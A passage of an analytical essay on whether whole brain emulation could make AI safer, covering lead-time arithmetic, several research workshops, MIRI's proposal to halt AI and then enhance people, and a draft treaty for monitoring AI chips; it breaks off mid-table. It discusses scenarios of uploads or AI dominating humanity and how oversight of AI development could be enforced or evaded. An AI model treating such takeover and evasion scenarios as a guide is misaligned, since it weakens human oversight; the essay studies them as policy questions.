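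The number also assumes that all the work speeds up. Some of it would not: a two-month training run still takes two months, which would feel like 167 years to uploads waiting for the result. Let *w* be the share of the work that has to happen in real time, and *k* the speed of the uploads. A four-year lead then allows as much work as biological researchers would do in

4 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*) years

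| Share of work in real time | Uploads at 100 times human speed | Uploads at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| 1% | 201 years | 364 years |
| 10% | 37 years | 40 years |

If a tenth of the work is slow, making the uploads ten times faster adds only about three years of work. Doing forty years of work in four years is still a large gain, but it is far less than four thousand. The four-thousand-year figure fits a problem that people can solve mostly by thinking. It fits alignment less well if Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest when researchers have a finished system to study.

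The atomic bomb is also an awkward precedent because Soviet spies helped shorten the American lead. An upload is a file, so a thief could copy it far more easily than a bomb.

### Can anyone make uploads come first?

Salamon was least certain about this. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience. Salamon thought hardware would be hard to influence. Automation was already helping with brain imaging. Neuroscience looked like the most likely bottleneck, and funders could put more money into it.

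But progress in any of the three also speeds up brain-like AI. A funder who wants uploads first therefore needs to know whether the money would speed up emulation or brain-like AI more, and by how much. Salamon had no estimate and concluded only that accelerating emulation was "at least worth investigating".

Salamon also raised the possibility that a partially controlled AGI could develop emulation first, and the uploads could then build a more sophisticated AGI. This order looks more realistic in 2026 than it did in 2011, since djbinder expects working out the functional model to require something close to AGI. But it gives up much of emulation's appeal, because people would have to keep an AGI under control before any uploads existed to help.

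### The 2011 workshop

People around the institute had wanted uploads to come first for some time. According to Salamon, in an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer path to AGI.

After the 2011 summit, the institute held another workshop over two days. One participant told the essayist gwern that everyone there wished uploads could come before AGI, which had been the main surprise. But they saw no way to get faithful uploads without getting neuromorphic AI first.

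The comment corrected a view reported by gwern (2013), who wrote in *Slowing Moore's Law* that people often regard uploads themselves as untrustworthy and dangerous. gwern argued that emulation needs enormous computing power, which depends on a few expensive chip factories, so governments could delay emulation by regulating those factories. This would be a kind of moratorium on uploads. A critic on the forum Hacker News objected that gwern had given no real rationale for the fear of uploads, and had confused the computing needed to run a brain with the imaging needed to scan one.

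The institute's short report on the workshop recommends against accelerating emulation. The participants put the chance of a good outcome at only roughly 14% if de novo AI came first. They still opposed a push for emulation because they thought it would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that less time to prepare would make a good outcome less likely. They offered this as their best guess so far and admitted that their way of collecting expert opinion had many shortcomings, so the 14% is best read as a record of how worried they were.

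When the report appeared online, one reader asked whether the same argument counted against speeding up de novo AI. The reply was that it did, and that the institute already recommended against doing so. The reader had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of rational choice, for fear of helping unsafe AI as much as safe AI. They suggested suspending such work until uploads or smarter people arrived, unless de novo AI proved so much easier that waiting was pointless. This would be a halt followed by emulation on a tiny scale, with a few theorists stopping their own research and nobody enforcing it.

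### Disputes over neuromorphic AI

Other readers doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first. One argued that a working model of a neuron is not much of a step towards a mind, just as an engineer cannot work out how to build an AI from a transistor. Another replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for intelligence, that the brain shows how to put them together, and that simpler parts of the brain would be running on computers well before a whole person was.

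AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* supports the workshop's view with an analogy. Someone in 1900 might have guessed that studying birds would lead to a fixed-wing aeroplane before a mechanical bird, because an aeroplane needs the aerodynamics but not the flapping. According to AISafety.info, however, Robin Hanson still expected as of 2024 that uploads would arrive before other cheap forms of AGI.

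Someone who replied to the workshop participant accepted that emulation research was risky but doubted that it was so certain to produce unsafe AI. Since the institute considered safe AI extremely hard to build, the writer wanted someone to compare the danger of pursuing emulation with the small chance that safe AI would win the race anyway. I think that is the right comparison, because a risky path can be worth taking if the usual one offers only a 14% chance.

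### What the leader has to do

The most damaging objection to the lead-time calculation came from the same online discussion. Uploads would give safety researchers more time, but they would give everyone else more time too. Suppose developers are on course to finish unsafe AGI at a rate *a* and safe AGI at a rate *b*, both constant. The chance that safe AGI comes first is

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

For this to be 14%, *a* must be about six times *b*. If uploads multiply both rates by a thousand, the thousands cancel and the chance is still 14%. Uploads help only if they change the ratio, for instance because a safety-minded group controls most of them. If that group could lower *a* to equal *b*, the chance would rise to 50%.

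The reader who had given up decision theory gave two answers. The first was that safe AGI is so much harder to build than unsafe AGI that, without uploads, safety researchers would need an enormous advantage in people and computers, while in the more even race to uploads a small advantage might be enough. The second was that whoever dominated emulation would already have most of what AGI could offer, and so would have no strong reason to rush. The objector replied that they might rush out of stupidity, and that safety researchers were unlikely to beat every rival anyway.

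I think the objection shows that the 4,000 years depend on the leader's restraint and on how close rivals are to AGI. Salamon and Shulman assumed a race and did not propose that any government stop it. In their scenario, the leader has to hold back from building AGI during the safety work and decide alone when that work is finished. This amounts to a private moratorium, with the leader's head start taking the place of enforcement. They did not say in the talk who the leader might be or how anyone could check its work. They also measured the lead against a rival nation or company in general, but a rival could skip emulation and build de novo AGI directly. If that rival is two years from AGI when the first upload starts running, the leader has two years, however far behind the rival is in neuroscience.

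An enforced moratorium would remove the need for one trustworthy leader, but it would have to bind the uploads as well. If inspectors came once a month, uploads running at a thousand times human speed would experience 83 years between visits. Either the inspectors would have to be uploads themselves, or the law would have to limit how fast uploads may run. A strict limit would take away most of the safety researchers' extra time.

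## The Foresight Institute workshops: speeding up emulation without a moratorium

At the later workshops where emulation researchers discussed AI safety, participants mostly looked for ways to develop emulation sooner while AI development continued, and they hardly discussed moratoriums.

Carboncopies held an early online discussion on 16 March 2019. Its founder, Randal Koene, interviewed three people about whether emulation would reduce or increase the danger from AI, and Wiley (2019) summarised the discussion in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. Koene saw a case for both. Uploads might help humanity keep pace with AI. But a malicious person who uploaded first might come to dominate everyone else, and the research might reveal how intelligence works and so set off the runaway AI that people feared.

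Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, doubted that uploads could keep up, since little could have kept horses competitive with cars. He also worried about uploads that are very capable but not quite human. If an upload can gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity, he thought, emulation might start a runaway process of its own. Ben Goertzel, who chaired the AGI conference series, thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered systems to do better.

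Sandberg was more hopeful. He and Koene concluded that emulation research would not necessarily help AI developers much, because it depends more on reproducing the low-level behaviour of neurons than on understanding the brain's algorithms. Participants in the 2011 workshop had feared that it would help them. Sandberg and Koene's view is easier to defend for scanning than for the functional model, because neuromorphic engineers would want to know the rules by which synapses learn.

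In Wiley's summary, nobody proposes halting AI to give emulation more time. Tallinn asked for more coordination in research. Sandberg worried that writing such as Bostrom's might slow AI research. He wanted people to face AI's dangers while the systems are still weak enough to manage.

### Oxfordshire, May 2023

By 2023 many researchers expected AGI much sooner. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that has supported early-stage technologies such as nanotechnology since 1986, invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire for two days that May. Sandberg chaired the meeting with Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, who explains the strategy in the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). If a concerted effort brought emulation forward, software minds with human values might already exist when AGI arrived, and their presence might make it less dangerous. Duettmann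 gives three conditions for this to work:

- AGI must not arrive extremely soon.
- A concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly.
- The effort must not introduce other risks or ethical problems.

The Future of Life Institute had published its pause letter two months earlier, but the workshop strategy treats the date of AGI as fixed. It therefore relies entirely on money and talent to develop emulation by that date.

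David Dalrymple of Oxford University presented a plan for uploading if AGI is ten years away. He ruled out neural dust (tiny implanted sensors that communicate by ultrasound) and electron microscopy with the usual stains for fats. He preferred expansion microscopy with fluorescent antibodies, which might reveal the receptors at each synapse. Machines would slice the brain and send the slices to many microscopes working in parallel. Researchers would also experiment on living slices of human brain and on organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a dish, so that AI could learn to infer a neuron's parameters from images of dead tissue. Dalrymple acknowledged that axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals, would be hard to trace in such images, but remained hopeful.

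Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome went further and discussed uploading a person within five years. He suggested that transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, could learn the structure of brain tissue much as they learn a language. Under his proposal, scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. The largest sample imaged so far is a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that a team from Harvard and Google took up to a year to image it. A whole brain is about 1.4 million times larger, so McIntyre's schedule would require imaging roughly a million times faster.

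Logan Collins of Washington University proposed expanding brain tissue and imaging it with X-rays at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces extremely bright beams. He estimated that one dedicated beamline could image a human brain in about a year, though images good enough for tracing neurons might take longer.

Other speakers gave reasons to expect slower progress. Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University complained that earlier talks had ignored glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell besides neurons, which he said make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. Barry Bentley, a bioengineer, said that a synapse connects only about 1% of the pairs of roundworm neurons whose activity is correlated. Some of the other pairs may be linked through a chain of synapses, but Bentley took the result as evidence that much of the signalling bypasses synapses altogether, in which case a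 connectome would leave it out. One working group proposed a model of the brain that would include glia and these other signals, and expected it to take 50 years to complete.

Jacob Cannell of the computing company Vast.ai argued that scanning, imaging and running an upload must also cost no more in total than AGI, because companies that want digital workers will buy the cheaper kind. Developers could spread the cost of one scan over many copies, but each running copy needs its own hardware. At the $300 million per upload worked out earlier, the hardware for ten copies would cost $3 billion.

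Cannell's condition is much harder to meet without a moratorium. If AGI were illegal, uploads would only have to be worth their cost, but while it is legal, emulation has to arrive before AGI and be cheaper, or else depend on indefinite subsidies from governments and philanthropists.

Lisa Thiergart, then with the AI safety training programme SERI MATS, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI arrives from ten years to five. She thought emulation might help with alignment but warned that regulation and moral objections could slow the work. She also stressed keeping technical findings confidential.

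The participants voted on one another's project proposals, and the Foresight Institute gave the top three $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The first prize went to a survey of imaging methods. The second went to a plan to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons and check that the emulation had kept a memory. The third went to a map of brain-computer interfaces (devices that connect a brain directly to a computer) that might help with alignment. The $2,000 paid someone to write a full specification for the simple emulation, a project that would have cost at least $550,000.

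### Berkeley, May 2024

About sixty people attended the next workshop, in Berkeley, California. They compared several ways of using neuroscience to make AGI safer, including hi-fi emulation (which starts from a detailed scan), lo-fi emulation, and prosocial AI (building traits such as empathy into AI systems).

| Approach | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi emulation of a human | $2–4 billion | About 10 years |
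| Lo-fi emulation of a mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Lo-fi emulation of a macaque | $100 million | 5–6 years |
| Lo-fi emulation of a human | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Brain-computer interfaces | More than $1 billion | More than 5 years |
| Gene editing of embryos | $10–100 million | Less than 5 years, to the birth of a baby |
| Prosocial AI | $1 million | 3 years |

The participants offered these as ballpark figures for comparing approaches, and Rao notes that they did not all agree on them. Some of the numbers conflict with others from the same workshop. The ten years for a hi-fi human are for research and development, and the participants allowed about five more for constructing the first emulation, which makes about fifteen in total if the two stages cannot overlap. The lo-fi working group estimated up to 20 years for a comprehensive model of a human, nearly three times the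 figure in the table, but only $5–10 million for studies in mice. Estimates made since then are longer. The baby in the gene-editing row would need about two more decades to grow up before helping with alignment.

The participants listed risks for each approach. Hi-fi emulation is technically difficult and could take 5 to 20 years, which might be too long, and even a partial emulation might influence how AGI develops. Research on brain-like AI could speed up unaligned AGI. Enhancing people's intelligence could help them build unsafe AGI sooner as well as solve alignment sooner, and the modifications might damage their mental health or change their values.

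The participants listed a "singleton" (a single dominant power) made of uploads that could compete with AGI as one benefit of hi-fi emulation. Koene had considered something very similar a danger in 2019. The participants reasoned that a sufficiently faithful copy of a human is aligned with humans. As with Eth's uploads, however, that depends on who is copied.

Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford was more cautious and, like Shulman, warned that natural selection could change uploads' values over time. Avramidou therefore wanted people to shape the uploads' environment to reward cooperation with humans.

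### The case for lo-fi emulation

Lo-fi emulation appeals to people who expect AGI soon because it might let researchers skip the slowest part of the work, understanding how neurons compute. In 2023, a working group proposed starting with a mouse. They would record video and audio of its entire life and train a neural network to reproduce its behaviour. They would then give the mouse and the network a new task and see whether both reacted the same way. Finally, they would scan the mouse's connectome to check that the two were functionally equivalent. The Foresight Institute put the cost at about $10 million.

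Catalin Mitelut of New York University planned to record rodents' brain activity as well. The resulting model would predict an animal's next behaviour and next brain state, much as a language model predicts the next word. The Berkeley participants said that engineers could train such models with existing methods, could modify them easily, and might finish them before AGI arrives, even if it arrives soon. They said engineers could also use the recordings to correct a scanned upload that behaved differently from the original brain.

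The main problem is getting enough data. Patrick Mineault of the Mila research institute estimated that there may already be nearly enough, because a million hours of neural recordings are equivalent to about a trillion tokens, the units of text on which language models train. But a million hours is 114 years of continuous recording, so researchers have to pool data from many animals and work out which neurons correspond across animals. Rao reports that they are making progress.

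Pooling recordings could defeat the purpose of a human emulation, because a model trained on thousands of people would be a model of a typical person. To turn it into one particular person, researchers would have to adjust it using that person's recordings alone. Wherever those recordings did not determine how the person thinks, the model would fall back on what is typical. This may be fine for studying a disease, but it is a serious weakness if the plan is to copy someone because they are unusually trustworthy.

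The participants also recognised that a lo-fi model might fail in situations unlike its training data. A new task is a reasonable test for an emulated mouse, but the equivalent test for an upload is whether it keeps its values while running a hundred times faster than everyone around it, and nobody has recordings of a person in that position. Easy modification is useful, but it also gives developers a simple way to produce the capable but not quite human minds that Tallinn feared.

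The hi-fi working group considered its own approach safer. Large collections of brain and behaviour data could be abused, and the participants thought it would be harder to tell whether a lo-fi model was conscious and could suffer. But a lo-fi mouse emulation is cheap enough to try. If a model trained on one mouse's life could not predict how that mouse handles a new task, there would be little reason to spend a billion dollars on a human emulation.

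### The prizes, the endowment and the roadmap

At the Berkeley workshop, Foresight proposed a $20 million programme of fast grants, with a grand prize for achieving whole brain emulation. It also said it would launch a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain and publish the rules in the coming months.

Neither the emulation endowment nor the mouse prize seems to have achieved much. The Foresight Institute was still raising money for the endowment in an appeal for donations ahead of 2026. In October 2026, its page *Fund the science and technology of the future* did not list the endowment among its programmes. The mouse prize lasted at least into 2025, when *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* described Foresight as its administrator. The October 2026 page does not list that prize either, though it includes $10,000 for the best project pitch at an event and another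 $10,000 for memes about positive futures. Probably nobody won the mouse prize, and it may never have opened for entries.

Carboncopies works with a campaign that offers a smaller prize, $100,000, to the first researchers who decode a non-trivial memory from a static record of a brain, such as a connectome. The campaign also awards $25,000 to each of four promising papers along the way. Success would be direct evidence that a scan of a dead brain contains the information an upload would need in order to remember.

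Foresight has done more through grants. In 2023 it began offering $1–1.2 million a year for neglected approaches to AI safety, including emulation, and it now awards between $2 million and $5 million a year across all its AI safety areas. One grant went to Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording for a project to measure how each neuron in the roundworm responds to its inputs, with the aim of simulating the animal's whole brain. This is useful science on a small budget. Even if Foresight spent $5 million a year on emulation alone, it would need four years to pay for the mouse emulation in the Berkeley table and 200 years to pay for the cheapest human one.

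The update to the 2008 roadmap was also late. Carboncopies was preparing for an update with the Future of Humanity Institute as early as June 2019. In 2023, Foresight aimed to publish "roadmap 2.0" at the 2024 workshop, but when that workshop came, a group including Sandberg, Koene and Thiergart estimated that they needed a few more months. According to the Foresight Institute, the 2025 workshop had a talk called "Implementing the WBE Roadmap".

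The closest thing to an update is the review that Zanichelli and colleagues published in September 2025, with funding from the Fieldcrest Foundation. Three of its five authors had taken part in the Berkeley workshop, and they thank Sandberg for his help. But the review has no equivalent of the appendix the Berkeley group had planned on how emulation could be used for AGI safety. The programme now has a detailed, current technical reference, but the argument that it would make AI safer still rests on workshop summaries a few sentences long.

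### The workshops of 2025 and 2026

About sixty people met in San Francisco for the 2025 workshop, which covered brain-computer interfaces, emulation and AGI. The Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* describes neurotechnology as a possible "AI defense strategy" that might help people collaborate or compete with AI systems, or teach developers how to build more human-like AGI. The 2011 participants wanted to avoid something close to this last outcome. Speakers included Boyden, on the path to simulating a whole brain, and Andrew Payne, founder of the brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio, on what circuit mapping could achieve in five years.

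In 2026 emulation became one topic among many. Foresight's September workshop in San Francisco covered AI for science in general, including neurotechnology, longevity and energy. Foresight also opened two centres, in San Francisco and Berlin, that offer funding, computing power and office space to teams working on AI for science and safety, including emulation.

The Foresight Institute's latest call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, closed on 31 October 2026. It describes emulation as a promising alternative to misaligned AI and offers grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, for hi-fi and lo-fi work. The organisers favour projects that can show concrete results within one to three years, because they assume that AGI may be close. That timeframe suits work on cheaper imaging or a better mouse model, but every Berkeley estimate for a human emulation was much longer. Grantees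 must also publish their code, data and results openly, which follows Eckersley and Sandberg's advice and goes against Thiergart's. Anyone building neuromorphic AI can therefore use the results too.

### What acceleration alone assumes about timing

Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 workshop report proposes pausing AI. The closest either comes is a note in the 2024 comparison that prosocial AI may need enforcement so that developers adopt its methods consistently. Such enforcement would affect how companies build AI but would not give emulation more time. However, some of the Berkeley participants worked for MIRI, which wanted a halt. Thiergart had moved there by then, and her colleague Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was in the working group on making people smarter.

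Without a moratorium, the strategy works only if the money can be raised and the research finished before AGI arrives. If AGI arrives ten years after the 2023 workshop, as in Dalrymple's plan, the deadline is 2033. On the Berkeley figures, a fully funded lo-fi human project that began in May 2024 would have finished in 2031, two years early, and a hi-fi project in 2034, a year late. Nobody provided that money, and if both projects began in January 2027, they would finish in 2034 and 2037, after the deadline. On Thiergart's five-year estimate, the deadline is 2028, which only a lo-fi mouse project could have met.

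The Berkeley participants answered that better tools, including AI, could shorten their timelines considerably. That is plausible, since AI has already made connectomics much cheaper. But the most powerful tools will arrive shortly before AGI, which leaves little time to use them. Suppose emulation needs ten years of work at today's pace, AGI is five years away, and AI speeds up the work only in the last of those years. Researchers would do four years' worth of work in the first four years and have to do the remaining six years' worth in the fifth. If emulation needs 20 years of work, as the lo-fi group estimated, they would have to do 16 years' worth in that last year. Some steps will not speed up that much. Collins's scan alone would take a year, unless someone built several beamlines.

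Uploads would have to arrive early enough, and in large enough numbers, to change how other people build AGI. An upload that began running only a month before AGI would have hardly any time to work on alignment, and its existence would not force any company to stop building AGI.

A fairly short pause could make a large difference if it came late. In the 20-year case, suppose AI makes emulation research six times faster in the final year before AGI, and governments then halt further AI development but let researchers keep the tools they have. The sixteen years of work left after the first four years would take two years and eight months at that pace, so the halt would have to last about 20 months beyond the original date of AGI. Without a halt, AI would have to make the research sixteen times faster to finish it in that final year.

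## MIRI: halt AI, then emulate or enhance people

Since 2023, MIRI has put much of its effort into pushing for a halt to AI development, whereas Foresight's workshops looked for ways to speed up emulation without trying to delay AGI. In a January 2024 footnote, MIRI proposed using the time gained by a halt to develop emulation. That footnote is the clearest published proposal to combine the two ideas.

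### The TIME article of 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in TIME on 29 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just released its letter asking for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky considered this better than nothing but refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power for any training run, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he said, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He later added that he was not proposing a nuclear first strike and did not expect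 governments to adopt the policy.

Yudkowsky's article does not mention emulation or any other way of making people smarter. He wanted the halt to provide time for safety research. He wrote that researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He was tempted to allow one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, not on text from the internet, and not to the point where it could talk or plan. Such systems could help to map brains or study genes, but he did not suggest either use and would have dropped the exception if it complicated the ban.

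By the following January he had become more pessimistic, writing on Twitter that he no longer believed civilisation as it stood would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He argued that people would have to become more intelligent first, because today's academic institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. In another online discussion he summarised his message as "back off and augment".

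### Soares's proposal

MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, by its new chief executive Malo Bourgon, ranked policy and public communication above research. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understands such systems far better. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

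MIRI does not want the halt to last forever. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Someone must therefore decide when work can resume, which regulators may find hard to judge. The footnote describes a way to avoid this problem, suggested by Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Researchers would stop pursuing de novo AGI and work on whole brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, but should first make some people smarter, for example by uploading them, and leave alignment to those people.

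Bourgon added that MIRI's staff had different levels of hope about this, and attached no budget or timetable to it. The argument for it is short enough to set out as four premises:

1. Officials will struggle to tell when AGI has become safe to build.
2. They could tell much more easily whether an emulation had succeeded.
3. Emulation is far less dangerous than de novo AGI.
4. It could provide many of the near-term benefits of aligned AGI, such as help in reducing other threats to humanity's survival.

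If all four are true, governments can permit emulation and keep the ban on AGI without first settling whether anyone has solved alignment.

### Can officials judge AGI?

They would probably struggle. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work on MIRI's technical governance team, explain why in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A modern AI's behaviour comes from an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than from engineers writing it line by line, and nobody can say with certainty why the resulting AI made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it either. An official would have to rely on experts, who disagree.

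One reader of the update objected that the same weakness might make it hard to persuade officials that alignment is unsolved. MIRI replied that an official can see fairly easily that the problem is open and that researchers have no agreed solution. That seems right, but only while researchers disagree. If most of them came to believe they had solved alignment, officials would have the same kind of evidence for ending the halt as they once had for starting it.

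Thiergart, by then on MIRI's staff, published a dissent in the update. She accepted a short-term push on policy but wanted MIRI to keep up substantial research, particularly on how regulators could measure safety scientifically. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from new laws. Her dissent did not concern emulation. But if the research she wanted succeeded, officials would have a way to judge AGI, and Soares's argument starts from the premise that they have none.

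### Can they judge an upload?

Unlike de novo AGI, an upload can be compared with an original. Before the scan, testers could teach a volunteer some invented words, record her opinions, and ask her friends what she is like. They could then question the upload on the same things. Researchers could rehearse the procedure on trained mice.

The comparison is limited because scanning destroys the brain, so testers can never put a new question to both the volunteer and the copy. Memory is also easier to test than character. An upload could pass a vocabulary test and still be more callous than the woman it came from, which would fit Bostrom's worry about competent uploads with damaged values. A fault in the slow processes that govern learning might take months to show.

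The advantage mostly disappears when anyone tries to make the upload more useful. A single upload that thinks at human speed, and no better than its original, would add only one researcher, at great expense. To do what Soares and Yudkowsky want, uploads would have to be faster, smarter or more numerous. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, lists what running a brain as software would allow, including faster processing, several copies started from the same state, and experiments that compare one change to the brain with another. But researchers would still have to work out what makes an emulated brain smarter. The improved version would have no original to compare it with, so officials would again have to judge an unfamiliar mind.

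### Is emulation far less dangerous?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this premise in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, whereas they expect an AI's motives to differ enormously from a human's, even if the AI is trained to sound human.

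A critic of Yudkowsky objected online that anyone who fears machines smarter than people should also be uncomfortable with people who have an IQ of 300 and an ordinary desire for status. Part of the answer in the supplement is to enhance people only modestly, so that they are just clever enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence without becoming superintelligent themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares would also start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and have them work in a carefully designed institution. Even with these precautions, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it reasonable to worry about a power grab.

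These precautions suit biological enhancement better than uploading, because the owner of an upload might be able to speed it up a thousandfold overnight by renting more computers, which a geneticist cannot do to a person. Uploads could be as safe as modestly enhanced people only if a limit on their speed and copying were enforced.

The other danger is neuromorphic AI, which was the main reason the institute's 2011 workshop recommended against accelerating emulation. The 2024 proposal is compatible with that advice only if the halt covers neuromorphic AI as well as de novo AGI.

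Officials would then have to tell neuromorphic AI apart from an unfinished emulation, which is much the same question that Soares hoped to spare them. A working model of how the cortex learns, with nobody's memories in it, is a necessary step towards an upload, but it could also be the core of an AGI. A rule that allowed only complete copies of particular people would be simple to state, but no laboratory could make a complete copy without running incomplete ones first.

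So the argument supports a narrower claim than the one in the footnote. An unmodified upload of a known person, running at human speed, would be easier to judge than AGI and probably much safer. The argument gives less support to the fast or improved uploads who might solve alignment, and least to the research leading up to them. It supports genetic enhancement better, because regulators already assess medical treatments and a person with unusual genes is still clearly a person.

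### How long the halt would have to last

In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years, or 2032. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, because one researcher said 52.

Sandberg's median date for emulation is 2064, 32 years after MIRI's median date for AGI. Unless extra funding sped up emulation, a halt would have to delay AGI by at least that long, and the uploads would then need time to work on alignment.

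Genetic enhancement of embryos would hardly be quicker. The Berkeley participants estimated that work begun in 2027 could produce a trained 25-year-old researcher in 2057, and that a decade of research would then last until 2067. Enhancing adults could save more than twenty years, but the methods are at least as speculative.

A halt from 2027 to 2067 would have to survive for 40 years. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasted to the end would be

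0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

At 1% a year the chance would be 67%. Yudkowsky does not assume a halt would be secure. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen says Yudkowsky sees human intelligence amplification (HIA) as a way out, perhaps the main one, after people have delayed AGI "unstably" for some time. On that view the delay and the enhancement depend on each other, because each year enhancement takes is another year in which the halt might fail.

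Benson-Tilsen also argues briefly that smarter people would make humanity safer. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the best one, so more intelligence probably helps. The first premise is weak, because a less intelligent species might never have learned to build AGI, or might have needed another thousand years. This objection matters less under a firm halt, when extra intelligence could not so easily go into building AI. The argument is therefore stronger for enhancement during a halt than for enhancement alone.

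### The 2025 book and its supplement

Yudkowsky discussed human augmentation again in a podcast interview in January 2025, and that September he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mainly argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The Decoder reported in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* that Yudkowsky told the New York Times he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be a consolation prize.

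Chapter 13 mentions enhancement, and the online supplement develops the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is unsolvable, but they think today's researchers are not skilled enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who reliably believed, wrongly, that they could turn lead into gold. In most sciences, researchers eventually discover such mistakes and learn from them, but a mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to do so.

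Einstein showed that another way of working is possible when he reached general relativity largely by thinking, from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they do not. In the best case, such people would succeed whenever they expected to.

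This would also give officials a way to decide whom to trust without understanding the theory. They could ask the enhanced researchers for, say, 50 confident predictions in fields new to them. A group that is wrong about a tenth of its confident predictions would get all 50 right only 0.5% of the time, while a group that is wrong about one in a hundred would do so 61% of the time. The test would therefore catch ordinary overconfidence, but it could not establish the reliability needed for a single attempt that must not fail. The predictions would also concern problems that people already know how to check, and superintelligence might not resemble those problems.

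Yudkowsky has declined to specify how the enhanced researchers should proceed. He wrote online that they can solve alignment however they like, and that any group that still needs his hints should wait and augment further. Some readers saw little difference between this and having AI systems do the alignment research. Others pointed out that enhancement is a problem in biology and starts from people, whose values are presumably decent. Uploading falls between enhancement and AI because it starts from a person and produces software.

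Emulation has almost disappeared from this version of the plan. The supplement's page for prospective researchers and funders, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, links to work on embryo selection, gene editing in embryos and adults, and brain-computer interfaces. It has no heading for emulation, which appears only in Benson-Tilsen's wider overview, which the page links to. Benson-Tilsen objects there, much as djbinder does, that scientists know too little about the slow processes in neurons.

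Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain the change. They mention biotechnology researchers who see promising near-term approaches, a claim that would be hard to make about uploading. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they also ask whether AI researchers might pick up ideas from a partial understanding of how the brain stores thoughts before biologists could finish their work. That worry would apply at least as strongly to emulation.

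They answer no to the question in that title. They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which could not have competed with the Model T. This contradicts the hope at Foresight's workshops that uploads or better-connected brains might keep up with AI. They also don't think enhanced researchers could win a race to build aligned superintelligence within six years. The plan needs many such researchers with years or decades to work, so it cannot run alongside AI development.

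The enhancement half is optional, however. Yudkowsky and Soares call it the most promising of several things humanity should try after a shutdown, but are very uncertain that it would work. People who dislike it can still support stopping AI and argue about enhancement afterwards. This is politically sensible, since a treaty would attract fewer supporters if they also had to favour genetically engineering people to be much more intelligent. It also means that MIRI could get its halt without any government wanting to pursue enhancement afterwards.

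They argue that if smarter people made science and medicine advance quickly, those who would find a long wait unbearable would have less reason to gamble on superhuman AI. In 2024, Soares made a similar point about the benefits of emulation. This is the best argument that enhancement could help keep a halt in place, though the benefits would arrive only after the halt had lasted many years.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

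Scher and colleagues give the most detailed account of what MIRI would stop. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The coalition would restrict training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations, find and monitor AI chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would be allowed only in monitored facilities.

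The table gives the proposed limits. The third column shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would take to perform that many operations at full capacity. The last column shows this time for 10,000 H100s, the low end of djbinder's estimate for one upload.

| Operations in a training run | Rule | 16 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7 days | Up to 17 minutes |
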